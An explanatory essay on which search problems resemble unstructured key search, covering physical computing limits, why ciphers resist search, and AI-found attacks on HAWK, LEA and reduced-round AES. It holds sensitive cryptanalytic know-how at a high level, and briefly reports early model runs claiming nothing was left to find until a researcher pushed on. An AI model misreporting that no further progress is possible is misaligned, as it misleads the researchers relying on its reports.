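# Which strategically important search problems resemble unstructured key search

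## What is an unstructured search, and how large a search does physics allow?

A search problem asks for something with a wanted property among a set of candidates, such as the key that decrypts a message, a molecule that blocks an enzyme, a proof of a conjecture, or a winning move. The set is often enormous, but its size is not a reliable measure of difficulty. A 128-bit key, as used by the cipher AES-128 (Advanced Encryption Standard), is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 or about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. Chess has more than a million times as many legal positions, about 4.8 × 10^44 according to a sampling estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025). Yet chess programs have for years beaten every human player, while nobody can recover a randomly chosen 128-bit key.

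A search problem is strategically important when whoever solves it first gains power, money or security that others lack. Codebreaking is the oldest example. Others include the search for new drugs and materials, mathematical proofs, working software, and flaws in somebody else's software. In most of these, checking a candidate takes far less work than finding a correct one, although clinical trials are expensive. Whether a problem resembles key search matters for judging artificial intelligence, because a more capable AI has little advantage over more hardware on such problems, but on problems that resemble chess, a better method can replace an astronomical amount of computing.

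The search space is the set of all candidates, and its nominal size is their number, including any that are never tested. An evaluation is one test of one candidate, such as trying a key, scoring a chess position or running a laboratory assay. The effective search size is the average number of evaluations a given method needs to reach an answer of a stated quality. Structure is any regularity that lets a searcher learn about untested candidates from one evaluation or from past experience. An unstructured search has no such regularity, so a failed test rules out only the candidate tested.

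*Grover search algorithm* (Borbely, 2007) defines a problem as unstructured when the searcher knows and assumes nothing about the solution space or the test. A printed telephone directory shows why the definition should refer to the searcher's knowledge. Someone who has a name can find the number among a million entries in about 20 look-ups, by checking the middle entry and discarding half of what remains each time. Someone who has a number and wants the name must read half a million entries on average, because the alphabetical order doesn't help with that search.

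### One marked item among N

A black box accepts a candidate and returns an answer without revealing how it works. Suppose it returns "yes" for one marked candidate among N and "no" for all the others. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, proved the basic theorem that the best possible method needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average.

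Testing the candidates in random order, without repeats, takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average, because the marked candidate is equally likely to be at any place from 1 to N. To see that no strategy does better, suppose the marked candidate is chosen at random. After m failures, the remaining N − m candidates are all equally likely to be the marked one, so it doesn't matter which is tested next, and every strategy that avoids repeats has the same average. Choosing between these strategies at random doesn't lower that average.

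For a 128-bit key, the average is 1.7 × 10^38 tests. Keeping a record of past failures only halves the average number of tests, since a searcher who guesses at random and forgets every guess needs N tests on average. A searcher who can run only T tests, where T is much smaller than N, succeeds with probability T/N.

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search N possibilities in about the square root of N steps, and *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* proves that no quantum method can do better. The paper also shows that extra machines speed up quantum search less than ordinary search. Splitting a search among a hundred machines makes it a hundred times faster on ordinary computers but only ten times faster on quantum computers.

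All of this applies to black boxes. A real cipher is a published algorithm that an attacker can study, so the bound applies to it only as long as nobody finds a way to exploit its internal structure.

### The same key with partial feedback

The search becomes much easier if the test instead returns the number of bits in which the guess and the key agree, even though the search space is the same size. The searcher starts with any string, say 128 zeros, and notes the count, then flips the first bit, keeping the change if the count rises and reversing it if the count falls. Repeating this for each bit in turn finds the key after at most 129 tests. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives the general bound of n + 1 tests for a string of n bits. The saving in bits, defined as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the tests random guessing needs to the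 tests this method needs, is about 121 bits out of 128.

Even 129 tests is more than necessary. Each count can take 129 values, so it carries at most about seven bits of information, and no method can find every 128-bit key with much fewer than 18 tests on average. Doerr credits Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi with showing in 1963 that random guesses, all fixed in advance, come close to this limit. The number of tests grows as n/log n for an n-bit key. For 128 bits the formula suggests between 18 and 37 tests, though it is strictly accurate only for very long strings.

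The plain yes/no test is so much worse because the box accepts only one kind of question, "is the key exactly this string?" The answer is almost certainly no, and an answer that the searcher can predict carries almost no information, in this case less than 10^-36 of a bit. A yes/no answer can carry a full bit, and 128 well-chosen yes/no questions, such as "is the first bit a one?", would identify the key if the box accepted them.

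With other kinds of feedback, searching the same 2^128 keys can take far fewer tests. If the test returns the number of correct bits before the first error, much as a safecracker hears each wheel click into place, the searcher needs about 64 tests on average. If the test instead weights each correct bit by a different power of two and returns the total, the first result reveals the whole key and the second test confirms it.

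Feedback can also be worthless. Droste and colleagues discuss a "trap", in which the score of every wrong string is simply the number of ones it contains. This score has nothing to do with where the key lies, so the average number of tests is again half the search space. Methods that move towards higher scores do worse than blind guessing, because they get stuck at the string of all ones. Droste and colleagues also prove that even a space with no false peaks, where every candidate except the best has a better neighbour, can require exponentially many tests if the uphill path is long and winding enough. Partial feedback therefore helps to the extent that it bears on the location of the answer, and cipher designers try to ensure that a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct gives output as random-looking as any other wrong key.

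### Worst case, average case and NP-hardness

Difficulty can be measured by counting evaluations, but complexity theorists more often count the computing steps taken by an algorithm that is given the full description of the problem, and study how that count grows with the size of the input. Worst-case results concern the hardest instance of a given size, while average-case results concern a typical instance drawn from a stated distribution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think NP is larger than P, roughly the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. If they are right, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

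The definition of "NP-hard" allows for problems that are manageable in practice, though people often take the term to mean "hopeless". Typical instances may be easy, and so may the particular instance that somebody cares about. An answer within one per cent of the best may be easy to find even when the best is not. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet delivery firms plan routes every day. Droste and colleagues looked for a theory because practitioners kept reporting good results from simple randomised heuristics, which theorists had largely left aside.

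Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case. Users draw their keys at random, so a cipher that was secure only for a few worst-case keys would be useless. Black-box search meets this standard because its instances differ only in how the candidates are labeled, so a random instance is as hard as the worst one. *Early days following Grover's quantum search algorithm* (2017) reports that the search is also hard on average for quantum computers, even when the task is only to decide whether a marked item exists.

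Neither NP-hardness nor black-box hardness implies the other. For example, finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, a problem called maximum clique, is NP-hard but needs few black-box evaluations. Suppose a black box scores any proposed group, returning its size if everyone in it knows everyone else and zero if not. With 100 people, testing all 4,950 pairs reveals the whole network, and one more test submits the answer. Before that last test, the searcher must compute the answer from the network, which may take exponential time that isn't included in the count of evaluations.

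Conversely, an easy problem can become an unstructured search. A navigation device with a map can find the shortest routes from one city to all others in moments. A searcher without a map might only be able to submit complete route plans to a black box, which returns a finite cost if every road in the plan exists and infinity otherwise. If the existing roads allow only one complete plan, the searcher is looking for a single marked item. Droste and colleagues found that scoring each destination separately removes this difficulty, and the number of tests then grows only linearly. The difficulty of a search therefore depends on what the test returns and what the searcher already knows, and both can change while the search space stays the same.

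### Three physical budgets

When a search has no structure to exploit, its feasibility depends on how many evaluations anyone could carry out. A physical budget is the number of elementary operations that a stated supply of energy, matter and time permits.

Bitcoin mining is an unstructured search that people run on a vast scale. Miners feed slightly varied data into a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled output of fixed length, until an output falls below a set threshold. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the network's average rate between 14 and 27 November 2026 as 1,038 exahashes, or about 10^21 hashes, per second. At that rate, miners would compute 3.3 × 10^28 hashes in a year. A miner found an output below the threshold every nine minutes and 18 seconds on average, so each success was equivalent to completing a search of about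 79 bits.

Mining machines cannot test AES keys. If they could test one key per hash, the whole mining network would have about one chance in ten billion of finding a given 128-bit key within a year, and would take about five billion years on average to find it.

Thermodynamics sets the second budget. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun gives off roughly 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, enough for about 4 × 10^54 erasures.

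That is enough for 10^16 erasures per key in a 128-bit keyspace. At one erasure per key, trying all 2^128 keys would take about as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station delivers in 31 years. Thermodynamics therefore does not rule out an exhaustive search of AES-128. The search is impractical because each trial takes thousands of operations, real machines use far more energy than Landauer's minimum on each operation, and nobody has nearly enough machines. For a 256-bit key, even one erasure per key would take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years.

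Landauer's figure is not an absolute limit, though, because a colder computer can dissipate less heat per erasure, and a computer that never erases anything could in principle avoid this heat altogether. Lloyd points out in *Computational capacity of the universe* that flipping a bit requires energy, but the computer need not turn that energy into waste heat.

Lloyd's own limit is much looser, but it cannot be avoided that way. It rests on the Margolus-Levitin theorem of quantum mechanics, which says that a system with average energy E above its lowest state can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total rate, because each processor then runs more slowly.

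Lloyd converts the density of matter in the universe, about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, to an energy density and multiplies it by the volume light could have crossed since the Big Bang. Dividing that energy by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by the age of the universe gives a total of about 10^120 operations, performed on at most 10^90 bits. For a universe near the critical density, which is just enough to halt its expansion in Lloyd's simple model, the total reduces to the square of the universe's age measured in Planck times of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. Lloyd drops factors of two and π, so the exponent is accurate to within about one. *The Observer World* (2026) repeats the estimate from a total energy of 10^69 joules and reports 10^121 operations, although its inputs give a figure closer to 10^120.

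For comparison, Lloyd made a deliberately high estimate that all the world's computers around 2001 performed no more than 10^31 operations in two years. Bitcoin mining alone now performs more than that in a year, since each hash takes thousands of elementary operations.

Evaluating one candidate takes many of the operations counted in these budgets. Testing a key takes thousands, and scoring a molecule by computer may take billions. A laboratory assay uses reagents and hours of somebody's time, which a count of operations doesn't include. The budgets therefore overstate how many candidates a searcher could evaluate, and by a wide margin outside cryptography.

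### Nominal sizes beside the budgets

The table below lists the three budgets and the nominal sizes of several search spaces in ascending order. Its last column gives the base-2 logarithm of each number, which is 128 for a 128-bit key. The figures for keys and Go are exact counts, rounded in the table, and Tromp's estimate for chess positions has a statistical error of under one per cent. The range for drug-like molecules spans 27 powers of ten because chemists disagree about which molecules to include. The proof is a hypothetical example with 50 steps and 100 choices at each step.

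Size alone does not determine which searches in the table succeed. AES-128 has a smaller search space than chess and falls within the solar budget, yet it is safe. Go has more positions than the number of operations the universe could have performed so far, yet programs play it better than any human. Most of these spaces are too large to search exhaustively, so any method that succeeds in them must leave almost all candidates unexamined.

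| Quantity | Kind | Number | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes in a year of Bitcoin mining, at the November 2026 rate | Budget | 3.3 × 10^28 | 95 |
| Drug-like molecules, low estimate | Search space | 10^33 | 110 |
| AES-128 keys | Search space | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 |
| Legal chess positions | Search space | 4.8 × 10^44 | 148 |
| Bit erasures from a year of the Sun's output, at room temperature | Budget | 4 × 10^54 | 181 |
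| Drug-like molecules, high estimate | Search space | 10^60 | 199 |
| AES-256 keys | Search space | 1.2 × 10^77 | 256 |
| Derivations of 50 steps with 100 choices per step | Search space | 10^100 | 332 |
| Operations in the observable universe to date, by Lloyd's estimate | Budget | 10^120 | 399 |
| Chess games of typical length | Search space | 10^120 to 10^123 | 399 to 409 |
| Proteins of 100 residues (amino-acid units) | Search space | 10^130 | 432 |
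| Legal Go positions on the full 19 × 19 board | Search space | 2.1 × 10^170 | 566 |

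## Why do ciphers and hash functions resist search, and has AI changed that?

An attacker looking for a cipher key can usually test guesses, because many files and network messages begin with predictable text. Anyone who intercepts one knows part of the plaintext (the readable message) and the ciphertext that the cipher made from it. For AES-128, which works on 128-bit blocks, the attacker encrypts the known block under a candidate key and compares the result with the intercepted block. A wrong key matches with probability 2^-128, and there are about 2^128 wrong keys, so roughly one of them will match by chance. Checking a second known block rules it out. Each test takes little compute and the right key is unmistakable, so the search is hard only because there are so many candidates.

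Inverting a hash function is a similar search problem. The attacker has an output, such as a stolen password hash, and looks for a preimage, which is an input that the function maps to that output. If a function with 256-bit outputs behaves randomly, each new input has one chance in 2^256 of producing the wanted output, so the search takes about 2^256 evaluations on average. Attackers can find many real passwords much sooner by trying common ones first, which exploits structure in people's choices rather than a weakness in the hash function.

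### Why a near miss looks like any other miss

Designers aim for the avalanche effect, in which changing any single bit of the plaintext or key flips each bit of the ciphertext with a probability of about one half. A key with one wrong bit then gives a ciphertext that differs from the true one in about 64 of its 128 bits, give or take six, and so does a key with 64 wrong bits. Only 128 keys have exactly one wrong bit, against 2.4 × 10^37 with 64 wrong bits, and the attacker can't tell which kind a failed guess was. Flipping one bit at a time therefore doesn't show the attacker whether a failed guess is closer to the key than the last one.

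Even a modest leak of information about the key could make a cipher insecure. If an attacker could confirm the first half of a 128-bit key separately from the second, the search would shrink from 2^128 tests to at most 2^65. Bitcoin miners together compute that many hashes in less than a twentieth of a second.

AES produces the avalanche by repeating a simple round ten times. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with key material. Changing one byte of the block changes four bytes after one round and all 16 after two.

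The remaining rounds are there because avalanche alone isn't enough. Without its S-box, AES would only move bits or add them without carrying, so each ciphertext bit would be a sum of plaintext and key bits. One wrong key bit could still change half the ciphertext, but a single known block would give the attacker 128 linear equations in 128 unknown key bits, which a computer solves in about two million elementary steps. A cipher needs to hide every usable regularity, including those that comparing near misses would never reveal.

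### A conjecture about randomness

In an ideal cipher, each key would select its own random scrambling of all possible blocks, unrelated to any other key's. Key search would then be exactly the black-box problem, and the proven bound of half the keyspace would apply. AES can't be random in this way, because tables for all those scramblings would exceed any physical memory, while AES fits in a few pages of code. Its scramblings must therefore contain regularities, but cryptographers conjecture that nobody can exploit them efficiently.

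A proof that ciphers resist search looks remote. Checking a key is quick, so if P equalled NP, keys could be recovered efficiently for any family of ciphers with increasing key lengths. Proving such a family secure would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the chance that they differ at 96%. He lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, then raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish that ciphers are secure, because it concerns only worst cases.

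Confidence in AES therefore rests on the record of attempts to break it. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger found an attack on the full AES-128 that takes about as much work as 2^126 encryptions, compared with 2^128 for trying every key.

### What fewer rounds reveal

Cryptographers learn more by attacking weakened versions with fewer rounds, where the scrambling is incomplete and traces of structure remain in the output. The standard way to look for these traces is differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of plaintexts that differ in a chosen way, then checks whether some difference between the two ciphertexts appears more often than expected by chance. The attacker can use such a bias to judge which guesses about the key in the last rounds are plausible, so a failed guess provides information about other guesses.

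In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained neural networks to spot these traces in Speck32/64, a small cipher with a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. The networks had to decide whether pairs of ciphertexts came from plaintexts with one fixed difference or from random data. They were right about 93% of the time after five rounds, 79% after six, 62% after seven and 51% after eight, compared with 50% for guessing. Gohr combined the networks with a selective key search and cut the work of attacking an 11-round version to about 2^38 encryptions, from 2^46 for the best earlier attack. The networks picked up patterns that the usual differential tables had missed, but their accuracy fell almost to chance by eight rounds, and the attack covered only half of the full cipher's rounds.

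### The attacks of July 2026

Large language models can search for structure more broadly because they can read the literature, propose an attack, write the code and test it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports several attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found. The table compares them with the best previously known attacks. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message, and the other three are ciphers.

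| Target | Part attacked | Best attack before | Attack by Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, at its smallest key size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 plaintexts, 2^99 work | 2^105 plaintexts, 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 work |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical key recovery, figures not yet given |

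The largest measured change among the ciphers was in an attack on LEA (Lightweight Encryption Algorithm), an international standard for low-power devices. The attack was previously infeasible but can now run on a desktop computer, although some keys are harder to recover than others. Anthropic reports no attack on the full cipher, which has 11 more rounds than the version attacked.

The AES result is smaller but shows more clearly what a search for structure involves. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, a method that double encryption illustrates well. Encrypting a message twice under two independent 128-bit keys gives 2^256 possible pairs of keys. An attacker can encrypt a known plaintext under every possible first key, store the results, then decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key and look for a match. This takes about 2^129 cipher operations instead of 2^256, but requires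 an enormous table.

The best earlier attack on seven-round AES, from 2013, builds such a table for four rounds in the middle of the cipher and guesses some key bytes to work through the outer rounds. For one of those bytes, it tries all 256 values and checks the table for each. Mythos found a way to compute a fingerprint of the data that doesn't depend on that byte, so one look-up replaces 256.

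*An improved attack on 7-round AES* explains why such a fingerprint exists. The S-box takes the reciprocal of each byte, in a system of arithmetic with 256 elements, and then applies a fixed linear scrambling and a shift. Let d be a difference recorded in the table, g the corresponding value that the attacker computes from the ciphertexts, and s the unknown byte. Then g = s²·d⁻¹ ⊕ s, where d⁻¹ is the reciprocal of d and ⊕ is addition without carrying. The unknown byte therefore only stretches and shifts the whole collection of reciprocals. If the fingerprint doesn't change under stretching and shifting, much as a triangle's angles stay the same when it is resized or moved, the attacker doesn't need to know s at that stage and can recover it in a later step.

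The fingerprint takes longer to compute than the old look-up, but other optimisations more than made up for that, for an estimated gain of between 200- and 800-fold. The attack now saves 37 to 39 bits of computing work compared with random guessing, up from 29. The attack also requires the holder of the key to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 20 trillion years at a terabyte per second. Counting those encryptions as evaluations reduces the saving to 23 bits. Nobody can run the whole attack, so the researchers ran it on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key and tested the parts at full size.

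Anthropic spent about $100,000 on computing for each of the HAWK and AES attacks. Early AES runs ended with model output claiming that nothing easy was left to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and a researcher had to prompt the model repeatedly to keep looking for new ideas. The central idea came after three more days of work. It then took two people nearly a month to check the result. The successful search was through possible methods of attack, and the model never had to try anything close to 2^128 keys.

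### Why HAWK had a symmetry to find

HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It is a public-key scheme, so each user publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. The public key must mathematically determine the secret key, and the secret key must make a hard calculation easy for its owner. An arbitrary scramble can't meet these requirements, so designers have to start from an orderly mathematical object.

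In HAWK that object is a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the lattice in a disguised form, and an attacker has to find the transformation that removes the disguise. Describing a general lattice in 1,000 dimensions takes about a million numbers, which would make the keys unwieldy. Designers save space by using lattices in which a few rows of numbers generate all the others by a fixed rule. This rule is a symmetry of the lattice, meaning that it moves the points around but leaves the lattice as a whole unchanged.

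Earlier researchers had proved that finding another suitable symmetry would allow an attack, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one. In general, a symmetry can let an attacker replace a lattice problem with one in fewer dimensions. Because the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension, this reduction removes a share of the security bits. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack took 60 hours. One of two cooperating copies of the model had rejected the idea as infeasible before the other made it work.

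Anthropic describes the effective key size as halved. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) gives a firm estimate of a smaller drop for the larger HAWK-512, from 128 bits of security to at most 108. Its estimate of 81 bits is speculative. HAWK's designers could restore the margin by doubling the keys, but the scheme would then lose much of its appeal, which was its compactness.

### The structured-lattice papers

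The post-quantum standards that NIST has already issued also accept structure in exchange for smaller keys. ML-KEM, which protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal, relies on it being hard to recover a secret from linear equations with small random errors added. Without the errors, an attacker could quickly solve for the secret with ordinary algebra. The equations in ML-KEM come from a structured lattice.

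On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices, including a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers, responded with its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a structure of size n with a fixed number of components, the algorithm's running time grows as n raised to a multiple of log n. If the multiple were one and the logarithm base 2, sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024 would take 2^64, 2^81 and 2^100 steps. An exponential running time such as 2^n would grow from 2^256 to 2^1024 steps over the same range.

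The real multiple is far larger. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-KEM. That vastly exceeds both Lloyd's limit of about 2^399 operations for the observable universe and what the best older attacks require. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components, which the new algorithm handles much less well. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) therefore advises organisations that use the standards to change nothing for now.

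Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack, quantum or classical, on lattices without the special structure. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind these lattices. It also found no better classical attack on mainstream structured schemes, although CIRG mentions separate work that uses the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers.

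Opinions differ on how much the attack weakens the standards. Shortly before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and asked why standards bodies had not accepted larger keys in exchange for less structure. CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the current standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. The two positions are compatible, since Aaronson was mainly concerned with how the resources needed for the attack grow, and agreed that present systems faced no imminent danger from this algorithm.

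### Findings that remain secret

The lattice papers did not explain all of that month's rumours. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat, and did not disclose the methods or name any algorithm. They are nevertheless moving up the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

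Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reactions. In one, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older scheme that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

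According to a more specific rumour, a laboratory had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, traces how the rumour spread and quotes Elon Musk saying he had heard it from several people. Nobody has produced evidence for it. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "cracked" is the wrong word for what the companies have.

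Elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA are both public-key systems built on clean mathematical structures. None of the official statements mentions a weakness in AES or a hash function, and the NSA still wants operators to adopt AES with 256-bit keys.

### Will language models break AES?

Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, argued three days after the July announcement that language models would not break the established symmetric schemes, meaning hash functions and ciphers whose users share one secret key. Proofs already cover how these schemes chain blocks together, so an attacker has to attack the scrambling core, which has no mathematical structure to reason about. BLAKE3, for instance, is a long sequence of bit rotations and two kinds of addition, with and without carrying, and mixing the two prevents a simple description in terms of either. Almost every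 known attack is a variant of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored thoroughly. They often need experiments to find a usable bias, because nobody can say in advance why it should exist. Thousands of hours of expert effort have mostly shown that versions with fewer rounds are easier to break.

In the AES attack, Mythos exploited the S-box's simple algebraic description, so the cipher does have some usable structure. But that relation does not survive the step that mixes bytes together, which limited the gain to one byte's worth of guessing. The need for experiments seems a smaller obstacle, since Mythos designed and ran its own. The argument from past scrutiny is strongest for AES and weaker for ciphers that fewer people have studied. LEA is an international standard, yet attacking its 13-round version went from far out of reach to taking an hour.

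In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that it would be "astonishing" luck if every cryptographic protocol in use survived mathematicians as capable as the new AI systems, but stressed that he had no specific information about a dangerous break. One weak public-key scheme would be enough to support this claim, because it concerns all protocols taken together. The joint statement of 5 December suggests that at least one such scheme exists. The statement also casts doubt on Aumasson's broader prediction that no established scheme of any kind would fall to a language model, but not on his narrower prediction about symmetric schemes.

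The most direct evidence for AES is that Mythos, pressed for days to find a better attack, got no further than seven rounds. That is only one model's failure, and the laboratories have since built stronger models. CIRG has asked them to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort went into each. This would show whether there is no news about AES because serious attempts failed or because few were made.

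Designers of symmetric ciphers can also respond to attacks by adding rounds, an easy fix that HAWK's designers lacked. Extra rounds slow the cipher somewhat but require no new mathematics. AES-256 already uses 14 rounds.

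## How can the structure of a search problem be measured?

One way to measure structure is to count how much searching it saves. Suppose a fraction p of all candidates meet the stated quality. Someone who guesses at random and forgets each guess needs 1/p tests on average. If a method has an effective search size of M tests, its saving in bits is

S = log₂((1/p) / M).

For example, if 1,000 candidates out of a trillion are good enough, random guessing takes a billion tests on average. A method that takes 1,000 tests saves log₂(10^9/10^3), or about 20 bits. If only the best candidate would do, guessing would take a trillion tests, and a method that found it in 1,000 would save about 30 bits. A saving is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the required quality.

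If the search avoids repeats, the baseline becomes an average of (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests when n of N candidates are acceptable, as Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Avoiding repeats makes almost no difference with 1,000 acceptable answers, unlike with a single key. For learned methods, it also matters whether M includes tests made during training, which can vastly outnumber those made on the problem at hand.

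Games and proofs involve sequences of choices, so a different measure, the effective branching factor, suits them. It is the number b for which b^d equals the number of nodes searched, where d is the depth of the search and a node is a position or a partial proof. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so searching every line of play ten moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, would mean examining about 2.8 × 10^15 positions. A program that reached the same depth by examining a million positions would have an effective branching factor of about four, because 4^10 is roughly a million. It would save 31 bits compared with exhaustive search, which is a different baseline from random guessing.

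### Landscapes

Both measures require running the search first, so researchers have also looked for properties of a problem that predict how a search will go. They picture the candidates as a landscape, where similar candidates are neighbours and each candidate's height is its score. For strings of bits, neighbours usually differ in one bit.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the scores of candidates a given number of steps apart. A candidate's score predicts its neighbours' scores well when the autocorrelation is near 1, and not at all when it is near 0.

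Fitness-distance correlation measures how closely candidates' scores track their distance from the best candidate. When higher scores are better, the ideal value is −1, because scores then rise steadily as the distance shrinks. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, reported that it often predicts how well a genetic algorithm will perform. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. By the usual rule of thumb, a problem below −0.15 is straightforward, one above 0.15 is misleading, and one in between requires a closer look at the data. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out a drawback, which is that the best candidate must already be known.

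*The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) uses a model whose ruggedness can be adjusted. A candidate has N sites, such as the amino acids of a protein. Each site's contribution to the score is a random number, drawn separately for every combination of its own state and the states of K other sites. At K = 0, a searcher can improve each site separately, so the landscape has a single peak. At K = N − 1, changing any site redraws every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring candidates are unrelated. For values of K between these extremes, changing one site leaves an average of N − K − 1 contributions unchanged.

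A searcher who only moves uphill gets stuck at any local peak, a candidate that outscores all its neighbours. With two states per site and K = N − 1, each candidate has one chance in N + 1 of being a local peak. For 20 sites, about 50,000 of the roughly one million candidates are local peaks. Kauffman and Weinberger applied the model to antibodies, which improve through about six to eight mutations during an immune response. A value of K around 40 reproduced that number of mutations, which would mean each amino acid's contribution depends on about 40 others.

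### Three scores for the same 20-bit strings

Suppose one of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits is the target, and each string can be scored in three ways. A helpful score is the number of correct bits. A misleading score is the number of wrong bits, except that the target scores 21. A yes/no score is 1 for the target and 0 for every other string.

The hill climber flips one bit at a time and keeps only improvements, as in the earlier example of the 128-bit key. Each run starts from a random string, and if a run ends without finding the target, the climber starts another.

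| Score | Correlation between neighbours | Fitness-distance correlation | Tests needed by hill climbing | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bits | 0.90 | −1 | 21 at most | At least 15.6 |
| Wrong bits, with 21 for the target | 0.90 | Almost +1 | 11 million on average | −3.4 |
| Yes/no | Almost 0 | −0.004 | 1.05 million on average | 0 |

Fitness-distance correlation can distinguish the helpful score from the misleading one, but autocorrelation cannot, because both landscapes are equally smooth. These figures are calculated from all the strings, and in practice researchers would have to estimate them from a sample. A random sample of 4,000 strings would have less than half a per cent chance of including the target. Without the target, every yes/no score in the sample is zero, and both correlations are undefined.

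With the misleading score, the climber moves toward the string in which every bit is wrong. Each run has a one in 524,288 chance of testing the target, so hill climbing does about ten times worse than random guessing. Yet a searcher who reversed every bit of the climber's final string would find the target in 22 tests. The misleading score contains as much usable information as the helpful one, and the failure comes from the method. Reversing the bits would not help in the trap that Droste and colleagues described.

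Even with the helpful score, the number of tests depends on the method. A climber that picks a random bit to flip each time needs about 59 tests, because towards the end most flips change a bit that is already correct. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) gives the general growth rates for a string of n bits as n for flipping bits in order and n log n for typical randomised methods. A bad landscape increases the running time far more. *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (2012) shows that the running time of simple evolutionary algorithms grows exponentially with n when the score is deceptive or the answer is isolated.

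### The no-free-lunch theorem

A search method can do well on one kind of landscape and badly on another. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no method is best when performance is averaged equally over every possible problem.

Let X be a finite search space and Y a finite set of possible scores. There are then |Y|^|X| possible functions f that give each candidate a score. A search method is a rule that chooses the next untested candidate from the record of candidates tested so far and their scores. The theorem says that for any two methods a and b, any number of tests m, and any sequence s of m scores,

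Σ_f P(s | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(s | f, m, b).

The sum runs over all the functions, and P is the probability that the method obtains the sequence s. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores obtained therefore has the same average for every method. On average, hill climbing finds the highest score no faster than a method that moves downhill.

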